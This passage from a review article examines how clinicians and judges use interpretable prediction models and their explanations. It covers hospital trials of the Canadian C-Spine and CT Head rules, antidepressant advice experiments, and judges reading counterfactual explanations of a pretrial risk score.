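| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | After each case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | At the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| It increased my understanding of how the model predicts | After each case | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
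| | At the end | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| I understood the explanation | After each case | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | At the end | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Participants rated attribution higher than rules in every row, but their ratings for rules were also positive. Attribution led by about 0.2 points, a fifth of one step on the scale, in the ratings after each case, after adjusting for other differences. These leads were too consistent to be explained by chance. None of the differences in the ratings at the end was statistically clear, partly because each person then rated each kind of explanation once instead of five times. In those final ratings, participants said they understood the rules almost as well as the charts.

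All these figures are the clinicians' own reports, which may not match how well they understood what they were shown. Brown and colleagues also used a more direct measure, in which participants were asked before and after each explanation to rank the five facts that they thought best showed the patient was in danger. They changed the rank of 0.81 facts on average after seeing a chart, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual.

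The charts had an advantage in this comparison because they gave clinicians more information that could change their minds. Each chart showed five to seven measurements, including every one used in the rule, while the rules averaged fewer than four conditions. The rules also tied each condition to an exact time after admission, which may have made them harder to use than a rule about a patient's age or medical history.

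Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found a similar preference among ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed the records of ten of the hospital's Covid-19 patients, along with predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could be treated at home. Two clinicians independently reviewed each of the 50 patients, which gave 100 sets of ratings.

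For each patient, the clinicians saw two explanations of the same complex model: an attribution chart made with SHAP, a widely used method, and a decision tree that could be read as if-then rules. They also saw a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model that represents how facts affect one another's probabilities. Infectious disease specialists chose the SHAP chart as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their reviews, and emergency doctors chose it in 44% of theirs. Each group did half the reviews, so the overall figure was 58%.

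The clinicians rated the Bayesian network lowest, although it was the only one of the three that was itself the model and therefore explained its own predictions faithfully. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the short training video may not have explained the network well enough. Most people find a Bayesian network much harder to read than a four-line list, so a decision list might have received higher ratings.

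In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They explained the network to 14 doctors in several ways, including decision trees up to three questions deep and linear models, which list a weight for each important fact. The doctors rated the linear models as the least useful information about the network, below the trees.

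The difference may arise because the weights of each linear model in this part of the study described a whole group of patients, such as those with a predicted risk between 80% and 100%, while the charts that clinicians liked in the other two studies showed what mattered for one patient. The heart failure study was also very small for its design, which divided the 14 doctors among eight combinations of information. Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants to get statistically significant results.

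### Different clinicians want different explanations

The emergency doctors in Pavia were more evenly divided than their colleagues. They preferred the tree in 36% of their reviews and the attribution chart in 44%. One of them, thinking aloud as he worked, said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Wang and Rudin had made a similar comparison for falling rule lists.

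But the tree also took longer to read. That doctor and an infectious disease specialist who also talked through her reviews each averaged more than 30 seconds on a tree and 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. Talking aloud probably slowed them down, so the difference between the times is more informative than the times themselves.

Bergomi and colleagues asked separately whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped with the decision. The two ratings usually rose and fell together, with two exceptions, both for the tree. Among emergency doctors and among clinicians with less than ten years' experience, how clear they found the tree had no reliable connection with how much they thought it helped.

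The researchers formed five pairs, each with an infectious disease specialist and an emergency doctor of similar experience, and each pair rated the same ten patients. No pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three explanations. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from specialty and how much from personal taste.

In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians thought explanations were more important after seeing some, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to work out a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. If so, a nurse might want a decision list that sets out what to do next more than an explanation of why a patient is at risk.

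Computer scientists may be poor judges of what doctors will want. Lahav and colleagues asked 30 machine learning experts to predict how much each kind of information would increase an average doctor's confidence in the neural network. The experts thought that linear models would increase confidence about as much as decision trees, and that doctors would care little about how the network had been trained. But the doctors rated linear models lowest, and they valued information about the training almost as highly as information about the data.

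The doctors' ratings suggested that they gained more confidence from changing a patient's details and seeing how the predicted risk changed than from learning whether each patient had survived. The experts had expected the opposite. A reader can make a similar check on paper with a decision list, by changing one fact about the patient and reading down the list again. In the laboratory experiments with rules about aliens, though, people found questions about such changes slow and difficult to answer.

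### Shorter rules, and what they leave out

Clinicians agreed most clearly that explanations should be short. In Brown and colleagues' final questionnaire, 32 of 38 respondents preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule, and 30 of 39 wanted attributions to show only the most important facts. Lahav and colleagues also found that doctors who received every kind of information about the network were less confident in it than some who received less.

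This is some support for short decision lists, but the question was about showing fewer conditions from an existing rule, and leaving out conditions changes what the rule means. In the rule about lactate, oxygen, breathing and heart rate, the four conditions together are enough to keep the patient in the riskiest group. If the screen showed only lactate and heart rate, a nurse might reasonably conclude that those two were enough, which could be false.

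When a decision list makes the predictions, hiding any of its conditions misstates the model. The only honest way to give clinicians something shorter is to build a shorter list, which may be less accurate.

Of the 39 clinicians in the American study, 18 wanted to see different kinds of explanation together. Of those 18, 13 included rules in their choice, 15 included attribution and 15 included counterfactuals. Rules may therefore be more welcome as an addition to a chart than as a replacement for it.

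To find out what an explanation should contain, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, asked experienced paediatricians to rate how important 20 kinds of information about a diagnosis were in seven situations. In some, the doctor was explaining the diagnosis to a colleague or to a parent who disagreed. In others, a program was explaining a diagnosis to the doctor. The researchers then designed screens to provide this information and tested them in a second study with paediatricians. According to Brown and colleagues, they also compared attribution, counterfactual and rule explanations, but wrote both the predictions and the explanations by hand.

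A decision list provides some of the 20 kinds of information directly. The rule that fits a patient gives facts in favour of the prediction, and its thresholds show where it would stop applying. But the 20 kinds the paediatricians listed also include facts that contradict the diagnosis, which a decision list usually leaves out. In the invented pneumonia list, for example, the rule that fits the confused man of 30 does not mention his confusion. An attribution chart could show his confusion as a bar counting against the prediction, if the model took it into account.

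### When a clear rule gives false security

Doctors may reject a rule they find easy to understand. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Ian-C Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for a program that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. In an earlier questionnaire, future users saw sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and chose five for the first design, including simplified rules that approximate how the program reached its recommendation.

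The researchers then built a mock-up with invented data and showed it to four physicians at a German university hospital. All four were training in anaesthesiology, had experience with ventilators and had taken part in earlier stages of the project. They saw the rule both as an if-then sentence and as a tree, and preferred the sentence. Three agreed that it was easy to understand and nicely presented, and the fourth did not answer. But all four disagreed that it was suitable for everyday clinical work, and they asked the researchers to remove it. Two wrote that it gave "false security", and a third wrote of a false sense of being able to understand the model.

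The researchers did not show the rules to the four nurses they met afterwards, so the study does not show how nurses would have reacted. The physicians had no such objection to the attribution chart, which they rated as suitable, although one asked what anyone should do in response to it. A chart of important measurements also simplifies the model, but an if-then sentence looks more like a medical guideline that a doctor could learn and apply elsewhere.

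Jung, Zerlik and colleagues record three reasons for the physicians' decision. The physicians thought the rule would make the model seem simpler than it was. They worried that inexperienced staff might learn rules that were wrong or that nobody had tested on patients. They also pointed out that a warning about the rule being only an approximation would take up screen space.

A decision list that is itself the model avoids two of these problems, because it cannot make the model look simpler than it is and needs no warning that the real reasoning is somewhere else. Rudin makes this argument for inherently interpretable models, and doctors here raised much the same concern about a rule they were shown.

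The worry about inexperienced staff still applies, because a learned list may show exactly how it makes predictions and still be unsound medical advice. For example, the dementia list treats forgetting the date as a sign of health, and a trainee who learned medicine from it would learn something false. Monotonicity constraints remove some rules like this, but doctors would still need to test the list on new patients before teaching it.

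Bergomi and colleagues' study gives another reason for caution, because clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which half were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. A much smaller problem was that the tree disagreed with the complex model for two of the 50 patients, so it was occasionally wrong about the prediction it was supposed to explain.

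A prediction counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so the over-reliance may be less serious than it looks. The two doctors who talked through their reviews seemed to find those cases harder, and either choice may have been reasonable for some borderline patients. The clinicians also saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, so the results don't show whether the tree made them more or less critical than the chart did. The three clinicians familiar with AI agreed somewhat less often, in 70% to 80% of cases.

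Brown and colleagues' study cannot help answer this question, because every patient in it was meant to look high-risk and the model rated all of them high-risk. They warn that explanations can lead clinicians to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong, and cite earlier experiments, including one on choosing antidepressants. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record each clinician's decision before and after every explanation, which would show whether a rule had changed the decision and whether the change had improved it.

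## What happens when doctors decide with a rule: experiments and hospital trials

Clinicians can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether advice and explanations change decisions. Clinicians chose antidepressants with and without a program's help, some of it deliberately wrong. Much more evidence comes from emergency departments, where doctors use clinical decision rules with real patients and researchers have tested some of these rules in trials across many hospitals.

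### Good and bad advice about antidepressants

Jacobs and colleagues recruited 220 clinicians in the United States through social media. Nearly nine in ten were psychiatrists, and all had prescribed antidepressants for at least a year. Each read 17 vignettes about people with depression and chose a drug for each. Every vignette mentioned a drug that had already failed and a medical reason to avoid certain others.

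Five of the vignettes came with no advice. The other 12 came with a recommended drug, which the researchers had picked but presented as the output of a machine learning model. Eight recommendations were good and four were bad. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest came with prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep.

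Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's score for a vignette was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, they averaged:

| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
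| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, the advice made no difference to scores, which averaged 0.356 with it and 0.357 without it. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have scored 0.667. Good recommendations raised scores, but by too little to rule out chance. Bad ones clearly lowered them, to an average of 0.299.

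Bad recommendations did the least damage when they came with prescribing rules. But only the score with facts about the patient, 0.262, differed clearly from the unaided score, and the gap between it and the score with rules, 0.327, could be due to chance. Each clinician saw only one bad recommendation with each kind of explanation, so these averages are imprecise. The experiment therefore does not show that rules protect clinicians from bad advice.

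These particular rules might help clinicians notice bad recommendations because they included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to prescribe it. A clinician could therefore see a rule that counted against the recommendation. The experts had also written the rules separately from the recommendations, so the rules were sound even when the advice was not. In a learned decision list, the rule the doctor reads is the one that produced the prediction, so it will seem to support the prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

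The harm that Jacobs and colleagues found barely showed in the clinicians' own ratings. The clinicians rated bad advice only slightly less useful than good advice, at 3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale. They were about equally confident with good advice, bad advice and no advice, and they found the advice about equally useful whichever explanation came with it. This is a reason for caution about studies that collect only ratings.

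Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, a fifth of the sample, chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Greater familiarity went with worse choices of drug, but also with higher ratings of the advice. This is hard to interpret, since people who rate advice highly would be expected to follow it, especially when it is right two times in three. Anyone could sign up online for a $20 gift card, so some participants may have answered carelessly, which would hide part of the effect of the advice.

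### A rule for injured necks

Canadian emergency doctors treat about 185,000 alert and stable patients a year who might have injured their necks, but only 0.9% have a fracture, according to Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*. Many of the others still have X-rays or scans, and may wait for hours in a rigid collar. The Canadian C-Spine Rule, named after the cervical spine, identifies patients who can safely go without imaging. Written as a decision list, it is:

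1. If the patient is aged 65 or over, has tingling in the arms or legs, or had a dangerous kind of accident, then take images.
2. Else if the patient has none of five reassuring signs, then take images.
3. Else if the patient cannot turn their head 45 degrees both to the left and to the right, then take images.
4. Else take no images.

Dangerous accidents include a fall of at least three feet or five stairs, a blow to the top of the head as in diving, a high-speed or rollover car crash, and a bicycle collision. The five reassuring signs are a simple rear-end collision, sitting up in the emergency department, having walked at any time since the accident, neck pain that did not start immediately, and no tenderness along the middle of the neck.

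Suppose a driver rear-ends a 34-year-old woman's car at a red light. She walks to the ambulance and complains of a sore neck. Line 1 does not apply to her. Line 2 does not apply either, because a simple rear-end collision and being able to walk are both reassuring signs. The doctor asks her to turn her head, she manages 45 degrees each way, and she goes home without images. Her 70-year-old father, who was in the car with her, needs images under line 1 even if he feels well.

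The doctor must check the first two lines before trying the third, because asking someone with a broken neck to turn their head could injure them further. But the order does not affect the final decision, because every line except the default leads to imaging. A reader who forgot the "else" would still send the right patients for imaging. Most of the learned lists described earlier mix opposite predictions, so the same mistake could change the answer.

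The rule is partly a learned model. Researchers derived it from 8,924 patients at ten Canadian hospitals between 1996 and 1999, according to *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*. Doctors checked each patient for 20 findings before imaging, and where possible a second doctor repeated the examination. The researchers kept only the findings that were strongly linked to injury and on which two doctors usually agreed. They combined these using a statistical method that splits patients into groups by one finding after another, much as a program builds a decision tree. Then they rewrote the result in a form convenient for doctors.

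Among those patients, the rule caught all 151 important injuries and would have reduced imaging from 76.5% of patients to 58.2%. The researchers next tested it on 8,283 new patients, and it caught 99% of important injuries.

Stiell, Clement and colleagues then tested whether the rule changed what doctors do. In *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (2009), they reported a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to each group. They paired 12 Canadian emergency departments with similar imaging rates and introduced the rule at one hospital in each pair. Doctors at those six hospitals agreed to follow the rule, attended a one-hour class, and received pocket cards and posters. To order images, they also had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The other six hospitals carried on as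 usual.

The trial covered 11,824 patients over two years, one before the change and one after. Imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% of patients at the hospitals with the rule and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the others. The following year, the researchers withdrew the reminders and kept counting without telling the hospitals, and the rates were 53.1% with the rule and 61.7% without it. The hospitals with the rule had started higher, but a drift back towards normal levels in both groups is unlikely to explain any of the change, because it would not have kept widening the gap.

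No patient who went home without imaging turned out to have an important injury. In this trial, the researchers could check the rule on only 23 important injuries, too few to exclude a serious miss rate. But across all three studies, the rule caught 99.7% of 380 injuries.

Even so, the doctors often misapplied the rule, although they had attended a class and had the criteria printed in front of them. Stiell and colleagues compared the ticked forms with their own reading of each case and found that the doctors had applied the rule correctly for 82.9% of patients. The most common mistakes were calling an accident dangerous when it was not, and overlooking a rear-end collision or the fact that the patient had walked. Some doctors may have misapplied the rule on purpose because they wanted the images anyway. The 82.9% figure covers only patients who had images, since doctors filled in no form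 for the rest, so it does not measure how often doctors sent someone home because they misread the rule.

### The same campaign for head injuries

The Canadian CT Head Rule is for adults who have briefly lost consciousness, lost some memory or become confused after a blow to the head. It calls for a CT scan if the patient:

- is still not fully alert two hours after the injury
- may have an open or depressed skull fracture
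- has signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, such as bruising around both eyes
- has vomited at least twice
- is aged 65 or over
- cannot remember the half hour or more before the injury
- had a dangerous accident, such as a car hitting them as they walked

A patient with none of these does not need a scan. This rule is simpler in form than the neck rule because a doctor can check the items in any order and stop at the first that applies. If a rule's form determined whether doctors adopt it, this one should have been at least as successful.

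Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2010), in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, tested the rule at the same 12 hospitals over about the same period. They used the same kind of campaign, with an agreed policy, a class, pocket cards and a compulsory form. CT scanning increased at the hospitals that introduced the rule.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
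| Patients in the trial | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging at hospitals with the rule, before and after | 61.7%, then 53.3% | 62.8%, then 76.2% |
| Imaging at the other hospitals, before and after | 52.8%, then 58.9% | 67.5%, then 74.1% |
| Imaging requests with the rule filled in | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Cases in which doctors read the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Images ordered when the rule did not call for them | 40 of 1,672 | 141 of 909 |
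| Important injuries missed by the rule | 0 of 23 | 0 of 88 |

The campaign failed to reduce scanning. The larger rise at the hospitals with the head rule could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that the rule increased scanning. Two hospitals had unusual results. Scanning rose from 72% to 95% at one that introduced the rule, and from 22% to 60% at one that did not.

### Why doctors followed one rule and not the other

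Doctors read both rules correctly about equally often, so difficulty in reading the head rule does not explain the difference. With both rules, they had trouble judging whether the accident was dangerous. For the head rule, Stiell and colleagues report that doctors misjudged this in 98 of 909 cases, usually by calling an accident dangerous when it was not. Doctors were wrong about alertness two hours after the injury in 52 cases, and about whether the patient had reached 65 in 18. "Dangerous" needs a definition separate from the rule that uses it. In the experiments with rules about aliens, separate definitions slowed readers more than anything else the researchers varied.

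The larger difference was in how often doctors ordered images when the rule called for none. They did so in 2% of the completed neck forms and 16% of the completed head forms. These figures are not quite comparable, because the neck figure counts only cases in which the doctor had marked the rule as negative, while some of the 141 head scans may have been ordered because the doctor misread the rule by mistake.

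The head rule also had few unnecessary scans to eliminate. Its validation study had suggested that hospitals could safely scan as few as 62.4% of these patients, and the hospitals that introduced it were already scanning 62.8%. For the neck rule, the target was 55.9% and the starting rate was 61.7%. This explains why head scanning did not fall, but not why it rose. Even if the doctors had skipped those 141 scans, the rate would have risen to about 67%.

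Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, interviewed eight physicians from four of the hospitals that had introduced the head rule. Seven called the evidence for it strong, and six regarded it as a professional standard, but they described many reasons for not following it. Scanners were available day and night, and patients were sometimes anxious and wanted a scan. On busy shifts, some physicians forgot the criteria or forgot to use the rule. They also disagreed about whether following it saved time, since one thought a scan moved patients out faster and another said every scan added an hour or two to the patient's stay.

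Some physicians mixed in steps from other head injury rules or ordered a scan when they felt uneasy about a patient who met none of the criteria. Others described the rule as a way to justify a decision or explain it to a family, and Curran and colleagues suspect that these physicians applied the rule after making up their minds. In interviews for the trial itself, many physicians told Stiell and colleagues that they could easily get around the form without consequences.

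These accounts are plausible, but they cannot fully explain why the neck rule did better. Curran and colleagues did not ask about necks, and crowding, anxious patients and doubts about what counts as a dangerous accident could have had the same effects there. Three of the eight physicians mentioned a fear of missing a brain injury, but doctors also have reason to fear missing a neck fracture, which can paralyse someone. The growing availability of CT scanners may have mattered more for heads, where many doctors had come to see a scan as standard care.

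A later attempt to encourage use of the head rule also had little effect. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging* describes a second randomised trial that combined reminders with feedback on doctors' performance and a wider programme to improve care. The scanning rate fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with the programme and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

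In *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, a post on an emergency medicine blog, Morgenstern (2023) argues that doctors should give up the rule because its effect on patients matters more than its accuracy, and the trial found no benefit. It is right to judge the rule by its effect on patients, but the trial tested the campaign to promote the rule more than the rule itself. Doctors at the comparison hospitals could also use the rule, and many probably knew it from journals and conferences. Doctors at the hospitals with the campaign often did not follow it. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every doctor followed the rule.

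### Decision support for children with head injuries

Scans expose children to radiation, so an American research network called PECARN developed two rules to show which children with head injuries can avoid a scan. One rule is for children under two and the other is for older children. Each lists six warning signs, which for older children include vomiting, a severe headache and loss of consciousness. A child with none of the six has a very low risk of a serious brain injury.

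Between 2011 and 2014, researchers built these rules into the electronic records of American emergency departments. After staff entered the child's signs, the software displayed the estimated risk of a serious brain injury and a recommendation about scanning. Thirteen departments took part, with 16,635 patients in the software group and 2,394 in the comparison group. The researchers did not assign departments to the groups at random.

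Scanning of very-low-risk children clearly fell at two of the four children's departments with the software, but only by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The falls at the other two were smaller and could be due to chance. The general departments with the software were already scanning only 2% to 4% of such children and showed no consistent change. In the comparison group, which did not have the software, scanning rose from 1.6% to 2.9% at one department and fell from 7.1% to 2.6% at another. The software therefore had a small benefit at best, and it did not increase the number of serious injuries that doctors missed.

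When researchers later interviewed 38 staff at six of the departments, many said the software was simple and fit well into their normal work. Its ease of use evidently did not change scanning much, perhaps because many of the doctors were already working in line with the rules.

*Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered* reports a similar pattern at a hospital in Beirut that adopted the rules in December 2013. The share of children who had a scan fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, which could be due to chance, but among children under two it fell from 25.2% to 16.5%, a statistically clear drop. The study had no comparison hospital, so a general trend away from scanning young children might also explain the drop in that group.

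### Doctors who improved before they used the tool

Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, report an unexpected result at the hospital with the probability chart for chest pain. The chart uses seven facts about the patient's symptoms and heart tracing to estimate the probability that the heart muscle is short of blood (Hagen, 1997). Earlier use of the same instrument had cut unnecessary coronary care admissions by 30%, according to McNutt and Selker (1988), in *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary*.

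Green and Mehr gave trainee doctors cards with the probabilities in some weeks and took them away in others, then compared the 89 patients admitted over the year. The cards made no difference. But the trainees had already become much more selective at least six months before the trial, after a departmental conference where they learned how the instrument worked. Their odds of sending a patient to the coronary care unit had fallen to about a sixth of the earlier level. If they had previously sent 90% of patients there, they would now send about 60%. With or without the cards, the trainees matched the best accuracy the instrument could achieve.

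Green and Mehr suggest that the conference taught the trainees which facts to focus on. If so, doctors might benefit from studying a decision list even if they never consult it while seeing a patient. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one small rural hospital and nobody compared that hospital with one that held no conference. Something else may have changed at the same time.

Later writers often tell this as a success for simple rules. *The power of simplicity* recounts that the two researchers replaced the chart with a fast-and-frugal tree, which as a list is:

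1. If the heart tracing shows a particular change, then send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. Else if chest pain is not the main complaint, then send the patient to a regular bed.
3. Else if the patient has any of a few other warning signs, then send the patient to the coronary care unit.
4. Else send the patient to a regular bed.

The tree would be easier to use than a chart of 50 probabilities, but Green and Mehr's results don't show how doctors decide with the tree. The improvement they reported followed an explanation of the chart, and their trial compared weeks with and without the chart.

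### What carries over to learned lists

The hospital trials are the best evidence that doctors can use a short ordered rule under pressure. Doctors apply the rule correctly about five times in six, and most of their trouble comes from conditions that require judgement, such as whether an accident was dangerous. A learned list with conditions like "frailty" or "altered consciousness" would probably cause similar mistakes. Its use would also depend on crowding, patients' anxiety and doctors' own habits, which seem to have mattered more in these trials than the form of the rule.

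Doctors had reasons to trust these rules that they would not have for a new list learned from data. Researchers had tested the neck and head rules on thousands of new patients before the trials began, and seven of the hospitals had taken part in that work. The doctors' departments had also agreed to use the rules. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning and Precision Medicine in Emergency Medicine* that emergency staff already know clinical decision rules, whereas machine learning has no standard place in their work. Despite these advantages, the head rule did not reduce scanning.

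Researchers also designed the Canadian rules to lead to unnecessary imaging far more often than to missed injuries. In the patients used to derive it, the neck rule caught every important injury but ruled out imaging for only 42.5% of patients without one. A doctor who follows it knows that nearly all its errors will be unnecessary images.

A program that only minimises wrong predictions gives no such assurance. If 0.9% of patients have a fracture, predicting "no fracture" for everyone is wrong only 0.9% of the time. CORELS, the program that finds the best-scoring decision list, would give this a score of 0.009. With the penalty of 0.01 per rule used in the earlier examples, even a perfect list with one rule would score 0.01, which is worse, so CORELS would return no rules and predict "no fracture" for everyone. A researcher can set a program to treat a missed fracture as much worse than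 an unnecessary X-ray, but someone has to decide how much worse, and doctors would need to know that choice.

Developers of short models sometimes consider practical use. For example, *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* uses routine hospital data to build fast-and-frugal trees that predict delirium, a state of confusion, after surgery. Among trees that predicted about equally well, the researchers preferred those with fewer questions, which are quicker to apply. But the Canadian researchers also checked whether two doctors examining the same patient would give the same answers. A list that performs well on stored records may do worse when different doctors judge its conditions at the bedside.

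A new list may also have to replace a rule that doctors already use. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, point out that a more accurate model can still be wrong about patients whom the existing protocol handles correctly. They propose a measure of this:

relative accuracy = cases that both the protocol and the new model get right / cases that the protocol gets right

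Suppose a protocol is right about 80 of 100 patients and a learned list is right about 85. If the list is right about only 72 of the 80 patients the protocol gets right, its relative accuracy is 90%. The hospital makes five more correct decisions overall, but the list is wrong about eight patients whom the protocol would have treated properly, and their doctors may have to explain why they abandoned the protocol.

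Sirocchi and colleagues tested the measure on two neural networks that predicted diabetes in 768 women. Their protocol had two rules, which predicted diabetes when body mass index and blood glucose were both high, and health when both were low. Training one network with extra weight on the women whom the protocol had classified correctly raised its relative accuracy and left its overall performance about the same. The same calculation would work for a decision list, and a hospital could use it to identify which patients to examine before asking doctors to switch.

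## What judges and lawyers say and do when a model is explained to them

Researchers have tested short ordered rules on doctors at work, but searches of a large online research archive in late 2026 found no experiment in which sitting judges used a decision list, though one may exist in a law journal. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review studies of risk prediction in criminal courts and report "substantial gaps" in researchers' understanding of how judges respond to a program's advice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that small decision trees can reproduce most of the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Those trees were built from court records, so they don't show how a magistrate would react to reading one.

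Many American judges see pretrial risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions have adopted one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which assigns points based on nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. The points are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without conditions, release under supervision or detention.

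### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud while they used the PSA with an added explanation. Four judges were from a state in the Mountain region and four were from a state in the Southwest. They averaged 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that already used the PSA.

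The researchers adapted real cases from a county in Iowa. For each one, a judge read the charge, the defendant's record, the two scores and a recommendation on a scale from A, the least restrictive, to F. After the judge made a decision, the screen showed a counterfactual explanation, which listed changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. The judge could then revise the decision. The judges completed between four and five cases on average in an hour.

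The general method for finding such changes is:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the defendant's actual record, f is the model, y′ is a different recommendation and d measures how far apart two records are. The answer is the smallest change that produces the new recommendation. With only nine facts, the researchers could try every combination. They kept the ones that were possible, differed from the actual record in one fact and led to a different recommendation.

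At first, all eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. In one case, the recommendation was A, and the screen showed that another missed court date would make it B and a pending charge would make it C. The judge began to weigh the pending charge against the missed date, as though the defendant had both. Other judges wanted to know what the pending charge was for. One judge saw two boxes, one listing changes that would make the recommendation milder and the other listing changes that would make it stricter, and asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" In a real court, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction that does not exist.

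When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped considering the explanations. One judge's question became the paper's title. Another judge felt "more firmly convinced" of being right.

The first four judges had received a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. For instance, if the recommendation depended on whether the defendant was 22 or 23, a judge who thought age unimportant could adjust for that. These four judges could then say what the explanations meant, but they still ignored them when deciding. Poor instructions don't seem to be the only reason judges ignored the explanations, although four judges are too few to be sure.

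### Rules about types of people

The researchers had hoped that judges would use the explanations to learn about the model. A judge might reasonably give a recommendation less weight if one small change would greatly alter it. Instead, the judges read each change as a statement about the defendant and dismissed it once they knew it was untrue.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Lawyers often reason about hypotheticals, such as whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. That question concerns something the defendant could have done differently in the events of the case, whereas the explanations described changes to the defendant's past, which is fixed by the time of the hearing.

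The results could have other explanations. Each judge made a decision, saw new information and was then invited to reconsider. In court, such an invitation usually means that the facts have changed. The judges also said that they cared more about the charge and the record than about the scores, so they may have had little reason to care how easily a recommendation would change.

One judge did see a use for the information. If a single fact could move the recommendation from B to E, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math". The judge might also ask about such a fact in court, for example whether someone who missed a hearing more than two years ago had since been through treatment.

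The other judges' objection matters for decision lists because every line of a list describes a type of person. The list that CORELS learned from Broward County's records predicts a new arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. A 23-year-old man with two prior offences meets both conditions, so a judge reading that line in his case has no hypothetical to misread. A list should cause less confusion than the explanations in this experiment, at least for the line that applies to the defendant.

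However, the same man would get the opposite prediction if he were 24. This is a good reason to be cautious about the prediction, but a judge can discover it only by thinking about a man of 24 who is not in court. The eight judges would probably have objected that the defendant is 23. They might object similarly to a risk printed beside a line, since a figure of 40% describes what happened to other people with the same recorded facts. A judge could agree that the line fits the defendant and still think it gives too little information about him to justify jail.

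A decision list might help with a different problem that came up in the interviews. One judge could not see why a defendant aged 20 or under with no criminal history scored 2 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The likely reason is that the PSA counts youth as a risk. A list that used age would have shown the judge this reason, though the judge might still have disagreed with it.

### Lawyers reading a model's rules

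Rules about types of people are better suited to deciding whether a court should use a model at all than to deciding one defendant's case. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students to make the first kind of decision. Of the 47 they recruited, 16 said they knew bail decisions in depth and 31 had some familiarity with them. In the main test, each of 41 participants saw, at random, either a bail model's own rules or one of three sets of rules that described the model from the outside, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

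The share of students who trusted the model was 9.1% among those who read its own rules and 88% among those who read the most favourable description. Each group had about ten people, so the first figure is probably one person out of eleven, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The favourable rules matched the model's predictions in about 98% of cases, and the researchers had warned the students that the rules described correlations, not causes.

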